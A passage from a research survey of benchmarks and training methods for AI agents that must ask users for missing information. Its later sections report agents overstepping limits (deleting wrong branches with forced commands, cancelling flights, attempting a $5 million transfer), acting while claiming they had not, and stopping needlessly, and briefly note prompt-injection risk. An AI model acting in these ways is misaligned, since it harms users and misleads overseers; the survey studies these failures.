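| Combined | 4.3% | 25.7% | 75.2% | 57% |
| All | 12.8% | 41.8% | 78.1% | 64% |

GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 12.8% without the user's information to 78.1% with it, so the information matters and the model can usually do the work once it has it. When the model had to ask for the information, it recovered less than half of this difference. That condition uses AppWorld-UL's stricter success rule, which also requires the agent to ask every necessary question, so the comparison slightly exaggerates the shortfall.

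Each underspecified or infeasible task has exactly one necessary question. GPT-5.5 asked it in 51% of the underspecified tasks and passed 38.2% of all underspecified tasks, so it passed about 75% of those in which it asked. The corresponding figure for infeasible tasks is 77%. These rates are close to the 83% and 80% it scored when it was told everything, so most of the loss on these tasks came from not asking, although GPT-5.5 may have been more likely to ask on easier tasks.

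Guessing sometimes worked on the underspecified tasks because some of them had few options. In one, the user wants to email a friend a workout note but has two such notes, so an agent that picks one without asking has a 50% chance of being right.

The simulated user seems reliable. Chen and colleagues checked 312 of its replies and found 4 wrong. When they used other models to play the user, GPT-5.5 scored between 39.2% and 44.5%.

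### Coding agents that must ask, and coding agents that may

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) separate an agent's decision to ask from its ability to use the answer. They had GPT-4o reduce the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to summaries that leave out the details an agent would need. A simulated user has the full issue, the developers' comments on it and the names of the files to change.

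In the first experiment, the prompt told agents that the user had hidden details and instructed them to ask. All six models resolved significantly more issues than with the summary alone, with relative gains of up to 74%. They still did worse than with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80% of its full-information performance, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61% and Llama 3.1 reached 54%.

In the second experiment, agents received either the full issue or the summary and could decide whether to ask questions. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the summaries and asked unnecessary questions for 8% of the full issues. A prompt that stressed the importance of asking reduced these error rates to 18% and 3%. The same prompt led Llama 3.1 to ask questions in almost every case, including for 93% of the full issues.

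Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question in the second experiment, whatever the prompt. In the first, where it had to ask, it asked the most questions, an average of six per issue, and had the highest success rate, 46%. A model that never asks voluntarily may therefore still be able to use the answers, and researchers who observe only voluntary questions could easily miss this ability.

The summaries are probably easier to recognise as incomplete than most real issues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with issues that human reviewers had marked as underspecified, and found that the real issues more often contained code, error messages and steps to reproduce the fault. A detailed report can look complete even if it leaves out an essential decision.

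### Ambiguity in the middle of a search

DiscoBench, the benchmark in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tests agents that answer research questions through a chain of web searches. Its 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, contain 463 ambiguous steps. The description in a step may fit several people or things, apply to several versions or dates, omit the criterion for a ranking, or contain a factual error. An agent that picks the wrong film at the first step, for instance, may then research the wrong director, even if it does every later step correctly.

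Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, the best of 11 models, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly with a neutral prompt. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports that accuracy rose by 27 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model, when the researchers removed the ambiguities. Search difficulty can't explain that increase.

Warning agents about possible ambiguity helped them notice it but improved their accuracy much less. For the ten models with results both with and without the warning, the average detection score (F1, which combines precision and recall) rose from 45% to 65% with the warning, while average accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions when warned, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%.

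The researchers also compared what agents did at the ambiguous steps. According to The Decoder, agents that searched and then asked succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 57% for those that guessed directly and 52% for those that searched repeatedly before guessing. The researchers conclude that repeated searching is often worse than guessing. The comparison shows that the extra searches were a poor substitute for the user's answer, but it doesn't show that they did any harm, because agents probably search longest on the hardest steps.

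### How early the answer has to arrive

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a May 2026 study from the consultancy PwC, measures how much a late answer helps. In its experiments on 84 LHAW variants, a message supplies the missing information partway through the run, as if the user had just remembered it. The agent has no way to ask for it. The researchers timed the message relative to the number of actions a model usually needs with complete instructions.

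The table gives pass@3 for missing goals (what to produce) and missing inputs (which data to use).

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
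| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, goal information and input information both lost about three-quarters of their value between 10% and 30% of the way through a run. Goal information fell from 38 points to 10, and input information fell from 13 to 3. These results don't support the sharp contrast the researchers draw, in which goal information loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a run while input information stays useful until about halfway.

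They also conclude that an answer in the second half of a run is worse than none. That is true of missing inputs on MCP-Atlas, but on SWE-Bench Pro even a goal supplied 90% of the way through the run raised the score by 25 points. Each figure comes from only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so two or three results can move it by 10 points. On TheAgentCompany, agents did so poorly even with complete instructions that the results show no clear effect of timing. The safer conclusion is that an early answer is usually worth more than a late one, and that how quickly its value declines depends on the task.

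The study also includes 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which agents could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through a session for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both are later than the ideal time to ask about an unclear goal.

In LHAW's own runs on tasks from TheAgentCompany, the same three models had asked much more often, in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs. The two experiments used different samples of tasks and may have used different prompts. The models ranked in the same order in both, but their rates differed too much for either set to describe a fixed trait of the models.

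### What the choice of tasks builds into the scores

LHAW and HiL-Bench both choose tasks partly by how models performed on them. LHAW labels a gap outcome-critical if agents failed without the missing information. HiL-Bench keeps a task only if its reference models pass at most 5% of the time without asking. Agents that don't ask questions therefore score low on these tasks mostly because of how the tasks were selected, and their scores don't measure how badly agents handle unclear requests in general.

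HiL-Bench's filter also rejects any gap that an experienced developer could fill without asking by using a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. This makes sense for a test of asking, but real requests contain many such gaps, and HiL-Bench gives agents no credit for filling them sensibly.

Selection also affects the scores with complete information. Trinh and colleagues required at least one model to pass close to 90% of the time when given all the answers. HiL-Bench's tasks are therefore unusual in that they are almost impossible without the answers and quite manageable with them. Ordinary tasks would probably show a smaller difference between scores with and without the answers.

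Some comparisons hold up despite this:

- **All answers supplied against the option to ask.** The filter for failure without questions doesn't determine either score. Claude Opus 4.6's fall from 90.7% to 39.3% on HiL-Bench's database tasks shows that it often failed to get information it could have used.
- **Different conditions on the same selected tasks.** The effects of a busy user or a late answer don't depend on why the researchers chose the tasks, though they may differ on other tasks.
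- **Models that can all question the same user.** This comparison is fair if none of the models had a special role in choosing the tasks. If one did, as GPT-5.2 apparently did in part of LHAW, its score without questions is the figure to distrust.

AppWorld-UL, Ambig-SWE and DiscoBench are less exposed to the problem because their designers removed or blurred information without first checking which gaps made models fail. GPT-5.5's 12.8% on AppWorld-UL is a real measurement because the benchmark's design didn't determine the result in advance, but it describes tasks built to require a conversation.

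Ambig-SWE's full issues also test whether agents ask unnecessary questions, and LHAW's benign variants come close to testing this. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of runs on outcome-critical variants and 58% of runs on benign ones, so whether it asked depended only weakly on whether it needed the answer. When Pu and colleagues made it write an explicit plan first, it asked more often on benign variants (88%) than on outcome-critical ones (77%).

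### Where agents lose the missing information

An agent can fail to notice that information is missing, notice and guess anyway, ask a bad question, or misuse a good answer. All of these errors appear in several of the experiments, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Agents notice missing information more easily when something goes wrong. In AppWorld-UL, GPT-5.5 asked the necessary question in 80% of infeasible tasks but only 51% of underspecified ones. An infeasible request often produces an error, such as when the agent tries to email an address that doesn't exist. But if the user asks it to attach a workout note and has two, the agent can attach either one without getting an error. The Decoder reports a similar pattern in DiscoBench, where agents detected factual errors most easily and had more trouble when several candidates fitted a description. This is one of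 the more convincing findings in this section because the two benchmarks use very different tasks.

It is harder to prove that an agent noticed a gap and then guessed. Chen and colleagues saw agents recognise a problem and invent the missing information, but they don't say how often. Trinh and colleagues report that, in one class of failures, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This happened in 9 of 20 failures (45%) when the agent had nobody to ask, and in 8 of 20 (40%) when it could ask. DiscoBench treats repeated searching as a sign that the agent has spotted the ambiguity, but an agent might also keep searching because it expects to find the answer.

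In Ambig-SWE, Llama 3.1 unhelpfully asked whether there were any known workarounds, which the user didn't know. Claude Sonnet 3.5 tended to explore the code first and then ask for something specific, such as which method failed. Exploring the code first also saves the user's time, because the agent doesn't ask for facts it could find itself.

Pu and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in the questions agents asked in LHAW. It flagged poor wording in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained a question, most often because the agent had combined several questions. Combining them may not be a fault, since many users would prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions. Questions about the wrong thing are more worrying, and they appeared in 41% of runs with questions on average and in 58% of those that failed.

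Misused answers seem less common, at least in LHAW, where the same judge found them in 7% to 15% of runs in which the agent asked questions. Some agents in AppWorld-UL forgot an earlier requirement after receiving an answer, and others asked several questions at once and matched the replies to the wrong ones. In Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder asked which files to change, received the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway. It resolved 40% of the issues in which it had asked for file locations and 48% of the rest.

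## Attempts to make agents ask better questions

Researchers have tried to help agents recover more of the missing information by rewriting the agents' prompts, adding a second model to look for gaps, and training models to ask questions. All three can improve results, but few of the experiments check whether the agents also avoid unnecessary questions.

### Prompts that tell the agent to ask

An early attempt is Ask-when-Needed, a prompting method that Wang and colleagues designed alongside NoisyToolBench. Before each tool call, the model must compare the user's request with the tool's documentation and ask about any detail that is missing or looks wrong. If no tool can do the job, it must say so. Wang and colleagues tested eight models and report that this worked significantly better than existing prompting methods.

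However, the prompt describes the kinds of fault that the researchers put into the benchmark and gives an example of how to handle each, so the result doesn't show how well the method would handle kinds of fault that the prompt doesn't describe.

In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also measured how much such a prompt burdens the user. Their 130 tasks run on a simulated iPhone, and the agent receives a log of 3,051 things the user has done. Some of the missing details are in the log, but only the user knows the others. If the user wants a table at "my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the log but has to ask about the time and the number of guests.

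Agents could ask questions at any point, but they rarely did. Ning and colleagues then added a clarification phase, in which the agent looks for details it can't determine from the log and asks about them before it starts work. Some details are known only to the user. In the table, recall is the share of these details that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that obtained a new one.

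| Model | Clarification phase | Recall | Precision | Tasks completed correctly | Messages to the user per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 85.0% | 42.5% | 53.8% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 69.0% | 60.9% | 35.4% | 0.84 |

Claude Sonnet 5's gain came from the details that only the user knew. It got 82% of those right, up from 41.5%, while its accuracy on details in the log stayed at about 74%.

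The tasks contain 0.89 user-only details on average, so these rates imply that, per 100 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's useful requests rose from about 23 to 76 and its unnecessary ones from about 15 to 102. Each additional completed task meant about eight extra messages for the user, or seven with Qwen. That seems acceptable when the agent is booking a flight, but not when it is choosing a playlist.

Giving the agent more of the log reduced unnecessary questions but didn't help it identify what it still needed to ask. Qwen's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2% as it received more of the log. Its written reasoning often mentioned the option of asking the user but then ended in a guess.

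The effect of a prompt also depends on the harness. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several coding products. With default settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 had a pass@3 of 7%, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 had 3%. The researchers then added detailed instructions on asking questions and a separate tool for asking them. The best versions reached 53% in Codex but only 15% in Claude Code. "MUST ask" wording raised Codex's average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code improved more when the instructions stopped it from inferring answers from the code.

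These instructions suit HiL-Bench unusually well because its designers made sure that agents couldn't find the missing answers in the code. One instruction was that even implicit answers in the code weren't good enough, and another was a warning that agents would fail if they didn't ask. In ordinary work, an agent that followed the first instruction would ask users about things it could learn by opening a file.

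### A second agent that looks for gaps

A coding agent has to judge whether the request is complete while also writing code. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) give these jobs to separate agents. The main agent explores the codebase and edits it, while an "intent agent" reads the record of its work and looks for missing information.

They tested this on a version of SWE-bench Verified with details removed from the issues. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on the revised paper, gives these results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

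| Condition | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Vague issue, no questions | 54.8% |
| Vague issue, one agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Vague issue, with an intent agent | 69.4% |
| Full issue | 70.4% |

The single agent recovered about 41% of the loss, and the pair recovered about 94%. Kimi K2.6 resolved 61.6% of the issues alone, 69.4% with an intent agent, and 72.8% when given the full issue.

With the intent agent, Claude asked questions on 68.8% of the issues, and it seems to have chosen those issues well. It resolved 76.9% of the issues on which it asked nothing, almost the same as the 77.6% of them it resolved when it couldn't ask. On the other issues, its success rate rose from about 44% to 66%. Kimi asked on 87% of the issues and averaged 8.7 questions, compared with Claude's 3.1, but resolved no more issues overall.

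The intent agent also led Claude to ask earlier. About 85% of the pair's questions came in the early and middle parts of a run, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late. This may explain some of the gain, since earlier answers are usually more useful.

Another group, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), got less encouraging results in *CONTRA* when they tried the same method on ClarifyCodeBench, where agents write Python programs from 419 incomplete descriptions and 80 complete ones. Each task comes with a list of the questions worth asking. Averaged over four models, the intent agent raised recall from 19% to 24% but lowered precision from 42% to 33%, and the F1 score rose only from 25.3% to 27.3%.

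The two results aren't directly comparable, because one measures finished code and the other measures questions. The intent agent may also be less useful without a large codebase to explore, since the main agent gives it less work to inspect. Still, the near-complete recovery on SWE-bench Verified may not carry over to other coding tasks.

Fang and colleagues propose a different method, CONTRA, which tests whether the answer to a question would change the program:

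1. A model proposes many questions, each with two plausible answers.
2. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the description already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on one answer and three based on the other, then runs all six on the same inputs.
4. It keeps the question if the two groups give different outputs on at least one input. At least two of the three programs in each group must agree on their output, so that a single programming error doesn't look like a real difference.
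5. It asks up to five of the surviving questions, using each reply to decide whether to continue.

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts names. Asking whether capital letters matter would pass the test, because the answer determines whether "adam" or "Zoe" comes first. Asking which sorting algorithm to use would probably fail it, because the output would be the same.

CONTRA's average F1 was 41.2%, well above the other methods. When Fang and colleagues tested it with GPT-5-mini, removing the step that runs the programs lowered F1 only from 35.4% to 32.6%, while removing the step that uses earlier replies lowered it to 26.7%. The full method still missed 62% of the listed questions on average. It also has to write six programs to test each candidate question, which would be slow for a large software project.

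### Training on HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks repeatedly and strengthens the behaviour that earns a higher reward. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 database tasks and, in a separate experiment, on 120 coding tasks. They tested it on 30 other tasks of each kind.

They didn't use Ask-F1 itself as the reward, because a single score at the end of a run says little about which questions were good. Instead, each question that targets one of the task's listed gaps earns 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question costs 0.1. At the end, the model also receives the share of gaps it found:

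reward = 0.3 × relevant questions − 0.1 × wasted questions + gaps found / all gaps.

If a task has four gaps and the model asks eight questions and finds three of the gaps, its reward is 0.9 − 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.15. If it asks nothing, its reward is zero.

This reward encourages questions even when most of them find nothing new. With four gaps, finding a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model finishes the task. Since every training task has several gaps, the model gets no practice in recognising a complete request.

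In a summary of the experiment, Trinh and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on coding tasks. Precision and recall both improved, so the model wasn't just asking more questions at random. It also solved a larger share of tasks, although it wasn't rewarded for correct solutions. There were only 30 test tasks of each kind, so a single task changes that share by more than 3 percentage points.

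Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than rules specific to databases or code. The transfer is good evidence that it learned something broader than facts about databases. But both kinds of task use the same question tool, have three to five gaps each, and reward specific questions over broad ones, so a model that had learned these shared features would also improve on both.

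### Rewarding answers that reveal the goal

Trinh and colleagues' method needs a list of gaps for every training task. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead reward a question if the user's answer makes the true goal easier to predict.

They add a small model, the clarifier, to τ-bench and start each conversation with a vague request. After each of the main agent's tool calls, the clarifier reads the result and either asks the user a question or stays silent. During training, the researchers have a written version of the user's true goal. They calculate how probable the model finds that text before and after the answer:

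reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)] / L,

where L is the number of tokens in the goal. Dividing by L prevents long goals from producing larger rewards. The average reward reached about 0.15 after 200 training steps, which means that a typical answer made each token of the goal about 16% more probable.

Staying silent earns zero, and a question that brings in distracting information can earn less than zero, so this reward, unlike the HiL-Bench one, can teach a model not to ask. For the reward to work, the simulated user must be strict, so it gives details only in response to specific, relevant questions. If it revealed the whole goal in reply to "Can you tell me more?", the clarifier would learn to ask that every time.

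The 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier was trained on 500 retail conversations, then tested with five agents on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success rose from 22.8% to 24.2% on retail tasks and from 24.5% to 29.9% on airline tasks. These gains average 3.4 points. The paper's summary reports 3.7, but its overall average doesn't match the paper's detailed results. The gains are modest, but they also appeared in the airline tasks, which the clarifier hadn't been trained on.

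The reduction in questions is clearer. With Qwen3-8B as the main agent, the untrained clarifier intervened 4.2 times per task without improving success, while the trained one intervened 1.3 times and raised success by 2.4 points. A version trained to get high ratings for its questions from a language model did equally well on retail tasks but lowered success on airline tasks from 14.3% to 8%, so highly rated questions may be of little use to the agent.

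Qwen3-8B succeeded on only 18% of tasks even when it received the full request at the start, compared with 15.4% for the vague request and 17.8% with the clarifier. The clarifier recovered nearly all of the loss caused by the vague request, but that loss was small because the agent failed most tasks for other reasons. The researchers also suggest that conversation works better than full information on airline tasks, but the scores were 17.3% and 16%, a difference of less than one task out of 50.

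This reward requires knowing the user's true goal, which is available in a benchmark but not in ordinary use. *InfoPO*, also presented at ICML 2026, rewards exchanges that measurably change what the agent does next. An agent can calculate this change without knowing the goal, but the change could be for the worse.

### The rise on the HiL-Bench leaderboard

Scores have risen sharply on Scale AI's public leaderboard for Trinh and colleagues' benchmark. The main list doesn't name its metric, but the scores are consistent with pass@3 over all 300 tasks. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex score 9.7% and 4.3% on the list, close to their pass@3 of 9% and 4% in the paper and far from their Ask-F1 of 34% and 28%. Nearly all entries use SWE-agent, the same harness as in April.

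| Model | Pass@3 in the paper | Pass@3 on the leaderboard, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 39.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 65.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not tested | 77.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Not tested | 79.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored about 15 points higher with no change of model, so the evaluation probably changed. Scale AI doesn't explain how. Comparing models within the current list is therefore safer. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 41 points on that list, compared with 56 points if Claude's April score is used. That is still a very large improvement in a few months.

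These scores are for agents whose prompts tell them that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when they can't find something, so the scores don't predict how often a product will ask with its default settings. GPT-5.5 scored 39.7% on this list but only 7% in Codex before the researchers changed the instructions.

### General judgment or a familiar test

A developer could raise its HiL-Bench score by training a model on the 200 public tasks. The other 100 are private, which should expose memorised answers, but the leaderboard doesn't give a separate score for them. Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 239 of the 300 tasks, so even if it passed every public task, it must have passed at least 39 private ones. GPT-6 Astra could have reached its score without passing any private tasks.

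The private tasks follow the same rules as the public ones, so they also can't reveal subtler adaptation to those rules. A model that had learned to expect three to five gaps and to ask narrow questions about each would do well on both sets.

Results on other benchmarks are mixed. GPT-5.5 asked questions about 53% of the gaps on HiL-Bench, but only 15% of the listed questions on ClarifyCodeBench with a plain prompt. Kimi K3 ranks ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the HiL-Bench leaderboard, with a pass@3 of 42.7%, yet on iPrefBench it asked for only 16% of the details that only the user could provide, while Gemini asked for 24%. The prompts and tasks differ, but a general ability to recognise missing information should produce more consistent results.

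The best evidence of a broader improvement comes from EA-Bench, where almost all of GPT-6 Astra's successes were grounded. Neither iPrefBench nor ClarifyCodeBench has published results for Astra, Muse Wonder 1.0 or Claude Fable 5.2.

The newest models probably are better at finding gaps when a task has several and the prompt invites questions. HiL-Bench can't show whether they also avoid unnecessary questions. Scale AI could test this by giving the same models the full-information versions of the tasks and keeping the question tool available. A model with good judgment would rarely use the tool.

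## Harmful actions under incomplete instructions

Most benchmarks score a wrong guess as one failed task, whether the agent returned the wrong shirt or deleted a database with no backup. Some researchers have instead measured how often agents do damage when a well-meant request leaves something out. Many other safety tests use malicious requests, or instructions that an attacker planted in material the agent reads.

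### ToolEmu and emulated tools

An early example is ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). Huang and colleagues describe it as a study of risks from underspecified instructions and constraints. ToolEmu uses a language model to emulate tools instead of running real ones. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay her sister for concert tickets but doesn't say how much. If the agent calls a bank-transfer tool, the emulating model writes a plausible reply, such as a payment confirmation. A second model then rates the risk of the agent's actions.

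Emulation lets researchers test agents with tools that would be dangerous or expensive to set up, such as bank accounts. They can also stage rare situations without writing software for each one. But the emulator may give a reply that the real software never would, or one that doesn't reflect what an earlier call changed. If it approves a transfer that a real bank would have blocked, the study counts a harm that couldn't have happened. The rating model can also misjudge what is dangerous.

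### How UnderSpecBench varies an instruction

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this uncertainty. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, tests coding agents on DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Agents use real lightweight programs, such as the version-control tool git, and coded imitations of heavier ones. A program then compares the state of the system before and after each run.

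The benchmark has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting stale branches (separate lines of work on the code), rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Ji and colleagues based each one on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. They then varied the instruction in three ways:

- **Clarity of intent**, at four levels, is how explicitly the user states the action.
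- **Certainty of target**, also at four levels, runs from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius**, at two levels, is whether the instruction places the action somewhere contained or on a shared or production system, where a mistake affects other people and can't be undone.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 instructions per task and 2,208 in total. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same.

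The task of deleting stale branches shows how the grading works. The names and wording in this example are invented to fit the benchmark's definitions. A repository has a finished branch called login-old, a branch called search-old with unfinished work, and a protected branch called release-old that belongs to another team. The user wants to delete only login-old.

| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
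| Fully specified | Delete the branch login-old from the test repository |
| Unclear intent | We're done with login-old in the test repository |
| Unclear target | Delete the old branch from the test repository |
| Large blast radius | Delete the branch login-old from the repository every team uses |

An agent that deletes only login-old achieves a *safe success*. If it deletes search-old instead, it has acted on the *wrong target*. If it deletes login-old with a forced command that skips git's safety check, it has gone *over scope*, because it used a more destructive command than it needed. An agent that deletes all three branches does what the user wanted but also makes both mistakes. Ji and colleagues count a run with either mistake as an *overstep*.

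The agents ran without having to confirm their actions, and nobody answered their questions. When the target is unclear, an agent can achieve a safe success only by guessing correctly. An agent that asks which branch the user means avoids an overstep but gets no credit. Ji and colleagues used a language model to sort the runs without an action into questions, refusals and other stops, such as dry runs. A human annotator agreed with the model in 85 of 100 cases.

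### How often agents overstepped

The table shows the five combinations of harness and model. OpenCode is an open harness that works with models from different companies. None of the models is a current flagship.

| Harness and model | Took action | Safe success | Overstep | Oversteps as a share of actions | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 20% | 28% | 58% | 38% |
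| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 25% | 32% | 56% | 11% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83% | 37% | 46% | 56% | 2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 21% | 27% | 56% | 45% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 16% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

Agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they took action, which is the range given in the paper's summary, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. DeepSeek V4 had more safe successes and more oversteps than any other model, because it acted in 83% of its runs and hardly ever asked questions. It would have an advantage on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks.

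Agents did by far the most harm when the target was unclear. When the instruction named the object exactly, 67.9% of actions were safe successes. At the vaguest level, only 8.6% were, yet agents still acted in 59.5% of runs, so about 54% of all runs at that level ended in an overstep. If there were fewer than about a dozen candidates, picking one at random would have succeeded more than 8.6% of the time, so either the wrong objects looked more attractive than the right one or agents often acted on more than one.

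Unclear intent had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4% of actions. About a third of actions overstepped even when the instruction named the target, so missing information does not explain all of the oversteps.

Agents acted almost as often when the blast radius was large, in 64.0% of runs with shared or production systems and 65.5% with contained ones. If agents weighed the stakes, they would need to be surer of the target before acting on a production system, and would act less often when the target was unclear. However, Ji and colleagues also added hints of a production system to the instructions with less clear intent, and agents acted less often on those instructions, which weakens the case that agents ignore danger.

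Errors were also more common where one setting affects many things. Agents exceeded their scope in 14% to 38% of runs on most types of system, but in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic systems and 77% on infrastructure and monitoring systems. The 77% figure comes from only a few tasks, and Ji and colleagues treat it as a trend.

They recommend a harness with a dedicated tool for asking the user, because Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. But the extra questions did not make it safer overall. It overstepped in about 32% of runs in both harnesses, and its safe successes fell from 25% in OpenCode to 16% in Codex. Nobody answered the questions in these runs, and answers might have made the model more useful.

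### Agents that stop when they shouldn't

An agent that never acts does no harm, so a rate of harmful actions is hard to interpret without a rate of needless stops. UnderSpecBench doesn't measure needless stops well, because Ji and colleagues report averages for each type of change but no separate result for the fully specified instruction.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both errors with 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differ by one change to the instruction, the tools or the environment, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. One ambiguous instruction is "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

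The best two of 17 models tied, with very different habits:

| Model | Both versions correct | Stopped correctly | Stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 65.4% | about 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 79.0% | about 19% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's statistics on how well each model told the two versions apart. Claude Opus 4.7 might suit a company whose agents move money but frustrate someone sorting holiday photos. Part of the difference between models comes from the harness. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 to the OpenClaw harness, it stopped correctly 92% of the time but completed fewer of the tasks it should have done.

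Across all models, agents passed an average of 51% of the pairs with a missing detail and 39% of those with an ambiguous action. They did best, at 67%, when they lacked a necessary tool. Similarly, agents in AppWorld-UL asked more reliably about infeasible requests than about underspecified ones.

When agents failed to stop correctly, they often did no damage. Agents stopped correctly in 59.9% of the runs where they should have stopped. In another 17.8% they withheld the action without telling the user why, which Liu and colleagues count as a failure. They went ahead in 19.7%, and in 2.6% they acted but claimed they had not. Half of the tasks only ask for information, so going ahead often meant giving a misleading report. Agents were no more careful when an action would change something, stopping correctly on 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of the informational ones.

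Some failures would have been serious outside a test. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million, and only a low simulated balance prevented it. In 74% of the failed runs on tasks where the problem appeared during the work, the model received the warning from a tool and carried on.

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested agents on instructions with a false premise. They took 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified and applied the correct fix before the agent started, so the reported bug no longer existed. Agents made needless code changes in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and harness. Many of these changes didn't affect the program's behavior, so the harm is milder than deleting a database, but somebody has to review and maintain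 them.

They also tested 150 issues with a faulty fix, where the agent still had work to do. The "Abstain or fix" prompt told agents to reproduce the bug first and to leave the code alone if the bug was gone.

| Model | Prompt | Needless change to fixed code | Wrongly left faulty code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Issue only | 35% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Abstain or fix | 20% | 81% |
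| GPT-5.4 mini | Issue only | 40% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Abstain or fix | 12% | 94% |

Given only the issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 65% of the properly fixed code and 71% of the faulty code unchanged. It evidently could not tell them apart, though the two sets of issues differ. The prompt made both models less willing to edit anything but did not improve their judgment of which code needed work. Because the prompt did no measurable harm on ordinary bugs without an earlier fix, a developer who tested only fixed and unfixed code would think it had solved the problem.

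An agent can also stop for no good reason and happen to be right. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) gives credit for not acting only if the agent first found out why it shouldn't. On 175 such tasks, success ranged from 34% to 73%. Claude Opus 5 scored 63% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66% in Codex. In a separate test where agents only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, GLM-5.2 was right 98% of the time in the same harness where it scored 34% on the interactive tasks. A model's judgment of a proposed action is therefore a poor guide to what it will do with tools.

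According to Liu and colleagues, Luo, Wen and Wang (2026) altered shopping, command-line and question-answering tasks in *Agentic Abstention* so that some became infeasible, then measured both whether agents stopped and how soon. Stopping late does little harm if the agent has only read files, but it may be useless after the agent has cancelled a flight.

*ASPI* (2026) finds that seeking clarification can make agents more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions reach the agent through material it receives.

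### Limits that nobody stated

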